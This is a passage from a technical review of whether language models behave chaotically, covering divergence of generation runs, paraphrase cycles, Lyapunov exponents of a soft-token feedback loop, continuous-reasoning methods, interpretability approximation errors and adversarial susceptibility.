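One could test this by measuring the first-divergence time, the number of steps before two runs with slightly different prompts choose different tokens. If the effect of the prompt change stays about the same size, the runs separate when they reach a step at which two tokens are almost tied. Halving a change that flips one choice in 500 would then make it flip about one in 1,000, so the average wait would double. In a chaotic system, halving the initial difference adds only a fixed number of steps, ln(2)/λ, where λ is the Lyapunov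 exponent.

Such a test would need a wide range of perturbation sizes. Jaca and colleagues chose sizes between 0.00025 and 0.0005 because smaller changes disappear in the rounding noise of their 16-bit calculations and larger ones can change the first token. Higher precision would allow smaller perturbations.

They did test the prompt's influence by restricting attention to the last w tokens:

| Attention window | Result |
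|---|---|
| 1 token | The runs never differed |
| Very small | The runs differed almost at once |
| Medium | The runs never differed |
| Large | The runs differed after a delay |

Each layer can pass a difference on by up to w − 1 positions, where w is the window size in tokens, so 28 layers can carry it further than w tokens but no further than 28(w − 1). With a window of one token, no position can receive information from another. With a medium window, the runs produced identical tokens until the changed prompt was out of reach, after which they could no longer diverge. With a large window, the changed prompt was still within reach when the runs first produced different tokens.

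Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth. The results with medium windows support a narrower conclusion, that attention carries the influence of the prompt and that this influence ends with the prompt unless a token has changed. In a chaotic system, a difference keeps growing without a lasting source. A medium window stops the splitting of the regions of prompt embeddings described above.

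They regard the sudden jumps as compatible with chaos. They argue that in discrete systems, nearby orbits can stay together while they pass through weakly expanding regions and separate quickly when they reach a strongly expanding one. They also compare language models to delay systems, in which the next state depends on a stretch of past states. On this view, the prompt is part of the state as long as it remains in the window, so changing it changes an initial condition. This is a fair answer to the objection that the prompt is an outside influence, but it does not explain why the difference vanishes when the prompt leaves the window, since a chaotic delay system would keep amplifying the difference.

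Their abstract uses the phrase "hallmark signatures of chaos", but in their conclusions they describe the results only as evidence for the possibility of chaos. They recommend Lyapunov exponents and fractal dimensions as tools for comparison, not as exact properties of the model. They also say that they cannot robustly estimate the largest exponent because tokens are discrete, and that they analysed full generation runs mainly in one model.

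Two different texts may still lead to the same result. Jones gave 256 school maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B and changed only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding. With greedy decoding, 2.3 per cent of the final answers changed.

### Loops and paraphrasing cycles

Greedy decoding often falls into a loop. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes repetitive and overly predictable language as a common problem of deterministic decoding. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) attributes the repetition to self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Greedy decoding can then stay in the loop until it reaches a length limit.

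Repetitive generation is the opposite of sensitive dependence. As the repeated token's lead in probability over the alternatives grows, a small change in the prompt becomes less likely to alter which token is chosen. The output repeats even though the state never repeats exactly, because the context keeps growing.

Other experiments feed a complete text back into the model. Each round starts from only the previous version, so context does not accumulate and the process is closer to an iterated map on texts. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models rewrote sentences 50 times. With greedy decoding, they usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle after a few rounds. With sampling, earlier versions took longer to recur.

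Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times and found cycles of length two, in which each version resembles the one before last. They measured this with

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An exact two-step cycle gives τ = 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B. An original text and its direct paraphrase were typically 0.68 apart, which corresponds to a τ of only 0.32. The cycles are therefore clear but inexact.

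Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cycles withstand disturbances by editing 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Part of the decrease must come from the edits themselves, which make the versions differ even if the model responds in the same way. Higher temperatures increased the differences between versions but did not remove the two-step pattern.

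They attribute the cycles to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model tends to return to it. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text. The cycles are good evidence against chaos in this kind of feedback, because the texts return to a similar pattern after small changes, but they do not show that a single long answer behaves the same way.

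### Conversations between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied a longer loop in which two models debate a controversial topic for 20 turns. They converted each response into a vector and compared where the conversations ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, the final responses tended to lie in a region typical of that model. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three different random seeds. The pattern also remained when both sides had a neutral role instead of opposing ones.

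Their separation score is weaker evidence. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the model's own spread. Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as separation, and the eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score can never be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

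In debates between different models, each model usually moved part of the way towards its partner's region. On a scale where 0 means staying at its own endpoint and 1 means reaching the partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's report that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages.

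Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like" by analogy with dynamical systems. Twenty turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay in a region indefinitely. Staying there would not rule out chaos either, since orbits on the Lorenz attractor also stay in a limited region while separating from each other. Two conversations could share a style and still differ unpredictably in their wording.

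### What does a feedback experiment measure?

Such results depend on both the model and the way the experiment feeds its output back. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, developed a test to separate these two influences, using a ring with a fixed number of tokens. In each sweep, the model visits every position in random order and samples a new token for it based on the r neighbours on each side. Two rings start out differing in one token and use the same random numbers and visiting order, so every later difference between them comes from that token.

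The growth rate of the number of tokens that differ serves as a Lyapunov exponent. It can only be a finite-time exponent, because the smallest difference is one token and the largest is the whole ring. In a ring of 48 tokens, growth at a rate of 0.18 per sweep could last at most about 22 sweeps.

At low temperatures, differences died out. The experimental design produced an apparent sharp phase transition at a temperature of about 0.44, which Vera Zúñiga measured to three decimal places before finding its cause. In the frozen phase, most of the ring consisted of newline tokens. Adding one beginning-of-text token to the input of Pythia-410m, a small language model, reduced the dominant token's share from 74 to 24 per cent. Models trained to fill in missing words, for which this kind of updating is natural, showed no transition.

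The exponent depends more on the experimental design than on which model is tested. With the design fixed, it varied by only 0.051 across ten models, whereas changing the radius and temperature for a fixed model gave values from 0.122 to 0.804. The exponent also changed during training, rising in Pythia-410m from −0.02 at step 256 to 0.19 at step 1,000 under the same design. It can therefore be used to track one model's development, but it is of little use for comparing models.

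Vera Zúñiga also changed a token in ordinary text generated by three Pythia models and let the models continue. The difference persisted in all 96 trials, as it would with any model, because ordinary generation never changes a token it has already produced.

When Wang and colleagues alternated between four models, the paraphrasing cycle still had length two, but when they also gave a model the previous paraphrase, the length became three. The cycle's length therefore seems to depend mostly on the task. Jaca and colleagues changed only the attention window, and this determined whether two runs separated at all, so the first-divergence time depends on more than the model.

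## Is a model that reads its own continuous output chaotic?

Selecting a token erases every difference too small to change the selection, which is a major reason ordinary text generation fits the definitions of chaos poorly. Some recent inference methods skip this step and give the model a continuous vector as its next input. Jones studied a simple loop of this kind in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In numerical tests over finite runs, the loop can be chaotic in the physicists' sense, because its orbits stay bounded and do not repeat, and nearby orbits separate exponentially.

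### The soft-token map

Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One step of the loop works as follows:

1. The model receives a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, followed by a single vector x of 896 numbers in place of the next token's embedding.
2. A forward pass gives a score zᵢ for each token in the vocabulary.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ, which are proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature.
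4. The loop averages all token embeddings eᵢ, weighted by these probabilities. This average is the soft token, and it replaces x.

In one formula, the map is

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) eᵢ

If the model gives "it" a probability of 0.7 and "there" a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "there". A slightly different x might give 0.701 and 0.299, and that difference carries into the next pass.

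This loop meets the requirements that a single forward pass does not. The prompt and weights stay fixed, and each new vector replaces the previous one instead of joining a growing context, so the same map F applies at every step. Every weighted average of embeddings lies in their convex hull, so F maps the hull into itself and its orbits stay bounded, unlike those of x → 2x. F is also smooth in models without expert routing, and it can be applied any number of times. Under these conditions, Lyapunov exponents exist for typical orbits by the multiplicative ergodic theorem. As T approaches zero, F becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token, except where two tokens tie.

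Jones varied the temperature and the steering strength α. Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position after one of the middle layers. The main steering vector points from the average of eight neutral sentences towards the average of eight philosophical ones, and at α = 0.07 the added vector is 7 per cent as long as a typical residual vector. The added vector does not depend on x, so the rule is still the same at every step.

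### What stretches a difference

The derivative of F shows where growth can come from. A small change δx in the input changes the final hidden state h by δh = J δx, where J is the Jacobian of the whole transformer. In this model the embeddings are tied, meaning that the same vectors serve as input embeddings and for computing the scores, so zᵢ = eᵢ · h. Each score changes by eᵢ · δh. Softmax raises the probability of tokens whose score rises by more than the average:

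δpᵢ = (pᵢ/T) · (eᵢ − ē) · δh

Here ē is the soft token, the average embedding. Multiplying each δpᵢ by eᵢ and adding them up gives the change in the next soft token, and the derivative is

DF = (1/T) · Σ_p · J

The matrix Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings each have substantial probability, and zero when one token has all the probability.

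If there are only two possible tokens and their embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, the covariance has size p(1 − p). The table below gives the factor p(1 − p)/T when the leading token's score is 1 higher than the other's.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | p(1 − p)/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.966 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.823 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.08 |
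| 10 | 0.525 | 0.02 |

The factor shrinks at low temperature, because the covariance vanishes faster than 1/T grows, and at high temperature, because 1/T becomes small. If the two scores are exactly equal, however, the factor is 1/(4T), which grows without limit as T falls, so near-ties can greatly amplify differences even at low temperature.

At high temperatures, convergence can be proved. A quantity confined to a range of length R has a variance of at most R²/4. So if D is the largest distance between two embeddings and M is the largest factor by which the transformer stretches a difference, DF stretches a difference by at most a factor of D²M/(4T). Above the temperature D²M/4, the map shrinks every distance, so all orbits converge to one fixed point.

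This bound is rigorous but far from tight. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is above 2,700 at every steering strength tested. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9, and some stretches within that range were periodic.

### Removing the transformer

Without the transformer, the final hidden state would simply be x, and the loop would compute scores directly from the soft token. With tied embeddings, this reduced loop cannot cycle or behave chaotically. Its output F(x) is the gradient of the convex function

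φ(x) = T · ln Σᵢ e^(eᵢ·x/T)

A convex function lies above its tangents, so φ(F(x)) is at least φ(x) + F(x) · (F(x) − x). Define an energy V(x) = ½|x|² − φ(x). Inserting the inequality gives

V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − ½ |F(x) − x|²

Every step lowers the energy by at least half the squared length of the step. A cycle would have to return to its starting energy, so the only possible cycles are fixed points. The energy is also bounded below on the region where the orbits stay, so the step lengths must shrink to zero, which rules out lasting chaotic motion.

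The cycles and chaos in Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore depend on what the transformer does between input and output. This argument fails for untied embeddings, because two tokens whose output vectors each point towards the other's input embedding can alternate at low temperature even without a network.

Steering creates chaos mostly by making tokens compete. In the chaotic settings of one scan, softmax and averaging together enlarged relative differences about 13 times as much per step as in almost unsteered settings at the same temperature, while the transformer's own contribution was nearly unchanged. When Jones left the network unsteered and shifted only the scores, 3.5 per cent of the settings tried were also chaotic, though mostly at temperatures above about 1.26, where the network itself can stretch differences.

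### The search for chaos

Each scan divides a range of temperatures and steering strengths into a grid of cells and runs the loop once per cell. After the loop has run for 300 steps to settle, the program starts a second copy 10⁻⁶ away. At each of the next 300 steps, it measures how much the distance between the two has grown and resets it to 10⁻⁶. The average logarithm of this growth estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent. A cell counts as chaotic if the estimate exceeds 0.001 and the state does not return to an earlier value within 32 steps.

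In the main scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30 per cent of the 262,144 cells met both conditions. Six hundred steps are too few to distinguish lasting chaos from a long chaotic transient, so Jones continued a random sample of 192 chaotic cells for 100,000 steps. The loop did not settle into a cycle in 143 of them, so the true chaotic share of the main scan is probably closer to 22 than to 30 per cent. In a second, wider scan, 176 of 192 sampled cells remained chaotic. The other cells in both samples settled into cycles after 600 to 97,500 steps.

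Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 dense models (models that use all their weights for every token), including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering in meaningless directions also produced chaos. In one scan, random directions made 7.6 to 12.5 per cent of the cells chaotic, compared with 6.8 per cent for the philosophical direction. All 19 prompts, including three that were each a single random vector instead of text, produced some chaotic regions, but those of the other 18 prompts overlapped with those of the original by only 1 to 37 per cent.

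Larger models gave mixed results. With steering, 20.8 per cent of the cells in a scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but only six of 1,024 cells were confirmed chaotic in a scan of Qwen2.5-72B. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, contracted where two dense models of the same family were chaotic. These comparisons show that the model matters. The loop's window matters too, since the share of tested temperatures with chaos rose from a third to more than four fifths when Qwen2.5-7B read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one. Chaos here therefore depends on both the model and the loop by Vera Zúñiga's test, which varies one and keeps the other fixed.

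### How cycles turn into chaos

Between the chaotic regions, the loop settles into cycles. In one of these cycles, the most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence", over and over. As the steering strength increases at a fixed temperature, this 3-cycle becomes a 6-cycle, then a 12-cycle, and so on. Each doubling takes a smaller increase in strength than the last, until the motion becomes chaotic.

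Many maps with a single smooth hump reach chaos through repeated period doubling. In the late stages, each interval between doublings is about 4.6692 times as long as the next, a ratio called Feigenbaum's constant. Jones located nine doublings, the last where a cycle of 768 steps loses stability. The seven ratios of successive intervals were 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.662, 4.667 and 4.6688. The early ratios depend on the path through the grid, but the closeness of the late ones to Feigenbaum's constant is hard to explain as numerical noise.

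The chaotic orbits also show the folding that chaos requires. In one case, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token text for all 2,000 steps measured, while the underlying probabilities never repeated. Jones recorded one of these probabilities once per repetition and plotted each value against the next. The points lay on a single hump, like a smooth tent map. This one-dimensional map's exponent was within 2 per cent of the full loop's. In three other chaotic cells, the largest exponent was positive and the next three were strongly negative, so differences grew in only one of the directions measured and shrank in the rest.

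A second set of tests concerned cycles that vanish. At certain settings a stable cycle meets an unstable one and both disappear, but orbits still slow down where the cycle used to be. Let u be the position along the slow direction and ε the distance from the critical setting. One trip around the former cycle then changes u by about aε + bu², where a and b come from the network's derivatives. The number of trips needed to cross the slow region is approximately

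n = ∫ du / (aε + bu²)

Jones wrote down forecasts for four such places, in two rounds, before running the test orbits. This formula came within one trip of the measured number in 42 of 48 cases. The six misses were all at the same place, where orbits crossed 3 to 5 per cent faster than predicted. The formula was only the secondary forecast in the first round, but the primary one, which counted discrete steps, did almost as well in that round, with 23 of 24. These tests show that the theory of simple maps can closely describe the complete transformer at the edges of some periodic regions, though they do not measure chaos directly.

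### What has a proof and what does not

For three cycles of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones supplemented the numerical evidence with proofs using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range wide enough to contain every possible rounding error. Jones proved that the map has a cycle of length 8 that attracts all sufficiently close orbits. A second proof established attracting cycles of lengths 2 and 3 at the same setting, so the starting vector determines which text the loop repeats. The proofs cover the full 24-layer network with its stored weights.

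Both proofs concern periodic motion, and neither establishes chaos. For a continuous map of an interval, a cycle of length 3 implies cycles of every length, but that theorem does not apply in 896 dimensions. For example, rotating a plane by a third of a turn fixes the centre and puts every other point on a 3-cycle, so there are no cycles of other lengths away from the centre. The evidence for chaos is that the exponents are positive and no cycles were detected over finite runs, which is the usual kind of evidence in physics.

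### Rounding errors as a test

If the exponents are real, they should predict how quickly rounding errors grow. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, for example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ should reach 1 per cent after about 107 steps. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in float64, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

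| Outcome within 1,500 steps | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| The two runs separated by more than 1 per cent | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| The most probable tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

The chaotic loops separated close to the predicted step, and the median ratio of measured to predicted time was 0.91. When the matrix shapes stayed the same, all runs were identical to the last bit. In Llama-3.3-70B, all 24 chaotic loops separated and none of the 24 periodic ones did. This contrast disappears in bfloat16, where rounding errors are so large that almost all loops, including periodic ones, separate within a step or two.

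Another test coupled two copies of the loop, so that each received a share c of the other's soft token. Mixing multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 − 2c at every step, so a small difference should grow at the rate

λ + ln |1 − 2c|

where λ is the exponent of a single loop. At three chaotic cells and seven values of c each, the measured rates were within 0.051 of this prediction. Whether a pair actually stayed together was harder to predict, since some pairs repeatedly separated and came back together even when the formula gave a negative rate.

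### Two competing tokens

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model feeds a mixture of tokens back to itself. Trained models preserve such mixtures badly even in one pass. Backour gave them vectors such as one half "blood" and a quarter each of "grass" and "sky", and asked for the colour. They answered red with an average probability of 99.5 per cent instead of 50. Untrained copies of the same networks kept the proportions closer to the original.

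To isolate the effect of feedback, Backour assumed that the network itself preserves mixtures perfectly and that only two tokens, A and B, compete. Let w be the weight of A and u = 2w − 1, so that u is 1 for pure A and −1 for pure B. Let Δ_A be the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers A to B when it reads pure A, and Δ_B the same after pure B. Mixing the scores and applying softmax gives

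uₙ₊₁ = tanh( (b + L·uₙ) / 2 )

where L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2. If b is zero, L is constant and L is above 2, even a slight majority for one token grows until the mixture is mostly that token. If L is between 0 and 2, all mixtures converge to equal shares, and the model can no longer tell 70/30 from 30/70. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves a general stability threshold for softmax feedback with a fixed matrix in place of the network, and the two-token case gives the same critical value of 2.

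For L = 4 and b = 0, the formula is the toy classifier with one tanh neuron per layer, which is not chaotic. The formula is not chaotic for any other constant L and b either, because tanh always increases and so never maps two states to the same one. So feedback between two tokens can amplify small differences but does not produce chaos on its own, much like the loop without a transformer.

In 50-step runs of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L changed from step to step but stayed mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Backour then divided L by a temperature and found that amplification switched to convergence near the predicted value. This agreement only weakly supports the theory, because Backour applied the formula to the measured values of L instead of running the models again.

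### Methods that feed back continuous states

The closest method in practical use is Soft Thinking, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, introduced to let a model reason without committing to one word at a time. It also feeds back an average embedding, but it differs from the soft-token map in several ways:

- It keeps all earlier soft tokens in the context, so the state grows.
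- It drops improbable tokens before averaging, which makes the map jump when a token enters or leaves the list.
- It stops once the model has been confident for several steps, and then writes the answer in ordinary tokens.

In practice the feedback may not be very soft. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B. They found that its predictions after a soft token were almost the same as those after the most probable token alone, and that the text resembled the output of greedy decoding. They used a temperature of 0.6, just below the range in which Jones found chaos without steering, although the models and loops are too different for a close comparison. Their improved version adds random noise, so the concept of deterministic chaos does not apply to it.

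Jones also used Soft Thinking in the previous section's batch test, which gave Qwen2.5-7B 256 school maths problems. The final answer changed for 21 per cent of them, compared with 2.3 per cent under greedy decoding. But the model solved only 22 to 30 per cent of the problems with Soft Thinking, and feeding back only the most probable token changed almost as many answers, 17.6 per cent. In three stronger reasoning models, nearly all changes occurred on problems where the output reached a length limit, and only 3 of the 480 answers that finished normally changed. These results give little reason to think that chaos affects the answers of a working Soft Thinking system.

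Other methods bypass the vocabulary. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used a method called Coconut to train a model to take its last hidden state as its next input. The factor Σ_p/T then drops out of the derivative, so only the network can stretch differences. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), methods of this type typically use about 10 continuous steps. Over 10 steps, a difference would grow 2.7-fold at a growth rate of 0.1 per step, and about 6,600-fold at 0.88, the highest rate Jones reports for unsteered 7B and 8B models. Nobody has shown that Coconut has rates like these. Its answers may also depend little on the loop, since *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that removing the continuous steps from fine-tuned Coconut models changed at most 1 per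 cent of predictions.

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) reports that the vectors in such loops drift further from the model's training inputs as the number of steps grows. Drift differs from sensitive dependence, because two runs can drift in the same direction and stay close together.

Training can determine whether a feedback loop is stable. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined the last hidden state with the embedding of the selected token. They trained the model by passing over a fixed text several times, with each position receiving the preceding position's hidden state from the previous pass. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when they ran more. Adding a third pass in 3 per cent of the training batches kept the model stable for 30 passes. On a fixed text, even the unstable model could not be chaotic in the long run, because the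 first position never changes, the second is final after two passes, and so on. The hidden states for a text of 1,000 tokens therefore stop changing after at most 1,000 passes, so the instability is growth over a finite time.

The soft-token map is therefore a clean test case, but it differs from how people usually run language models. The map keeps the prompt fixed and carries only one vector from step to step, whereas ordinary generation feeds back discrete tokens and keeps all the earlier ones in the context.

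### One pass of a chaotic loop

Each step of the soft-token loop is one complete forward pass followed by softmax and averaging. Repeating this step can produce chaos, but a slight change to the forward pass can make the loop periodic instead. At a temperature of about 0.70, the loop settles into the "The existence" cycle at α = 0.0642 and is chaotic at α = 0.0652, a difference of 0.1 per cent of a typical residual vector.

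The stretching in one step is not enough to tell whether a cell is chaotic or periodic. In the wider scan, the largest stretch per step was typically about 20-fold in chaotic cells and 13-fold in periodic ones, and its average logarithm was positive in every cell. As with the layers of a single pass, most of this stretching does not accumulate from one step to the next. Along the 8-cycle that Jones proved to be attracting, every step stretches some difference, by factors of up to 21, but over all eight steps every difference shrinks to less than two thirds of its size.

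Jones also measured how many steps it takes to get the sign of the exponent right. For 24 cells, Jones multiplied the derivatives of several consecutive steps, took the average growth rate of the product, and compared its sign with that of the exponent over the following 2,000 steps. Single steps gave the right sign in 13 cells, and averages over overlapping windows gave it in 23 cells at every window length from 17 to 29 steps. About twenty steps were therefore enough in this sample, or 480 layers of computation in a 24-layer model. The derivatives came from orbits the loop had already followed, so the method can recognise chaos in a recorded run but does not predict it from the weights.

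## What follows for predicting and explaining a network?

A network's gain, the total factor by which it enlarges a difference in its input, can be large without chaos. Three conclusions seem to follow if a network is chaotic: nobody can predict its output, explanations of its inner workings will break down, and tiny changes to an input will fool it. Most of the evidence on these conclusions concerns gain.

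### Predicting the output

Predictions of a chaotic system fail because nobody knows its starting state exactly. In the doubling map, someone who knows the start to 20 binary digits can forecast about 20 steps, and each further step requires another digit. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the number of extra digits needed is also fixed. If the pass enlarges differences by at most a factor G, predicting the output to a given accuracy requires log₂ G more binary digits at the input, or ten digits for G = 1,000. In practice the input is a text or image file, which a computer stores exactly.

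The claim that one cannot predict a network's output without running it usually means that no shortcut exists, which is a separate question from whether the network is chaotic. The doubling map is chaotic, but its state after n steps is 2ⁿx mod 1, so one can jump to step 1,000 without computing the states in between. In a digital circuit, by contrast, the gates restore every signal to a clean 0 or 1, which removes small disturbances, yet there may be no quicker way to learn the result of a long calculation than to carry it out.

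The exact wording of a long generated answer is harder to predict than the output of a single pass, because each generated token becomes part of the next input.

### Errors in an approximate model

Researchers often explain a network by replacing part of it with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for a recognisable concept. A transcoder imitates a whole feed-forward block in a similar way. Both introduce errors that later layers might enlarge.

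*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-4, with an autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power. The damage followed a power law in the size of the autoencoder's error, so more accurate autoencoders did steadily less harm. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error into a part they could predict linearly from the original vector and a remainder. Each part raised the loss in proportion to its size.

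Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether these errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found that they hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size, but in follow-up studies the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation vector towards another. The errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as other changes of the kind the network normally encounters.

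Replacing several layers at once is a harder test. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream at four to seven of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with a new type, ReSAE, which learns only what a linear prediction from the previous selected layer doesn't explain. In one test, every autoencoder received the original model's vectors, and in the other it received vectors that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The last column converts the rise in loss into the factor by which the typical probability of the correct token changes.

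| Autoencoder | Input | Rise in loss | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | Original vectors | 0.026–0.058 | 0.97–0.94 |
| ReSAE | Vectors with earlier errors | 0.743–1.093 | 0.48–0.34 |
| Ordinary | Vectors with earlier errors | 1.591–2.371 | 0.20–0.09 |

Errors clearly build up, but the network's own layers need not be the main cause. Poduval and colleagues attribute the build-up to later autoencoders receiving vectors unlike those they were trained on. The table supports this, because the last two rows use the same network and the better autoencoders roughly halve the damage.

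In a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, they replaced four layers with ordinary autoencoders. The joint damage was well below the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. If the errors had reinforced each other, it would have been above the sum. (Part of the shortfall may arise because several autoencoders lose the same information.)

### When the explanation and the network drift apart

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder of 10 million features. Its average reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent. They tested prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, and the most probable next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of them.

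To study a single prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and add the part of each block's output that the transcoder misses back as a fixed "error node". An attribution graph then shows how strongly each feature influences the others and the output. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes make this replacement match the original model exactly on that prompt. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right.

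Ameisen and colleagues tested the explanation by making the same small change in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then compounded, with the direction of the response becoming gradually less accurate. Errors in its size could become catastrophic, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible, since it stops the replacement from rescaling its vectors as the original model does.

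This is the best evidence that explanations can fail over many layers, but such failure does not require chaos, or even a gain above 1. Suppose every layer of a network only rotates differences, without changing their length. If an explanation predicts each layer's response with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and its errors are independent, the similarity is 0.33 after five layers and 0.11 after ten.

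The graphs remain useful over shorter distances. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off single features, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graphs. Errors can also stay confined to certain inputs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model but kept the old transcoder. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the input through features alone, fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on neighbouring prompts.

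The size of an error is a poor guide to how much it harms a network's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block of Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear correction. This reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did but matched the model's predictions better. The effect of an error also depends on its direction. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed vectors in different directions, pushes in the most sensitive direction changed the predictions up to about 70 times as much as pushes in the least sensitive one.

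Networks can also shrink disturbances. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams, measured along that vector, decayed exponentially over the following layers. The angle between the two streams also shrank. Such corrections make a network less sensitive, but they can make it harder to explain. In the models where Patrawala and colleagues found that layers counteract each other, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. A layer may therefore partly erase a feature that the previous layer wrote. An accurate description of the previous layer's output would then include content that later layers hardly use.

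### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Kent proposed in 2022 to explain this weakness by analogy with chaos. Kent calls a network sensitive to its input if differences grow from layer to layer. The main measure is the susceptibility ratio:

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|

Here h is the network, and δ is a small change to the input, chosen using a few steps of gradient-based search to move the output as far as possible. Distances are root mean squares over all coordinates, which makes it easier to compare vectors with different numbers of coordinates. For 32 photographs of food, the image classifier ResNet18 enlarged such changes about 747-fold, a rate of 0.368 per layer.

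Kent also built convolutional networks (a common design for images) of different depths. The table gives the average susceptibility ratio for those with 32 channels, and the growth rate per layer implied by the ratio after training.

| Layers | Ratio with random weights | Ratio after training | Rate per layer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 | 1.82 |
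| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 | 0.12 |

With random weights, the ratio grew roughly exponentially up to 32 layers, as the analogy predicts. After training, it was much larger but levelled off with depth, and Kent calls this growth closer to logarithmic than exponential. Training may not explain the whole difference, since the untrained networks received random noise and the trained ones received photographs. The ratio also levelled off in trained ResNets, where it was 781 with 18 layers and 847 with 152, so the rate per layer fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Storm and colleagues later found a similar pattern at decision boundaries.

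Networks with a higher ratio were less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.911 at one attack strength. This makes the ratio a useful measure, but it does not support the analogy with chaos in particular, because any function's output is more likely to cross the boundary between two classes if it moves further under attack.

Kent uses the ratio to estimate how large a change must be to alter the answer. In one example, the two leading classes score 2.1 and 0.6, and they become equal if both move to 1.35. Over all five classes, this is a distance of about 0.47. With a ratio of 25, an attack would need a change of about 0.019. Kent warns that the estimate is too high to be a guarantee, because it uses an average ratio and a guarantee would need the largest one.

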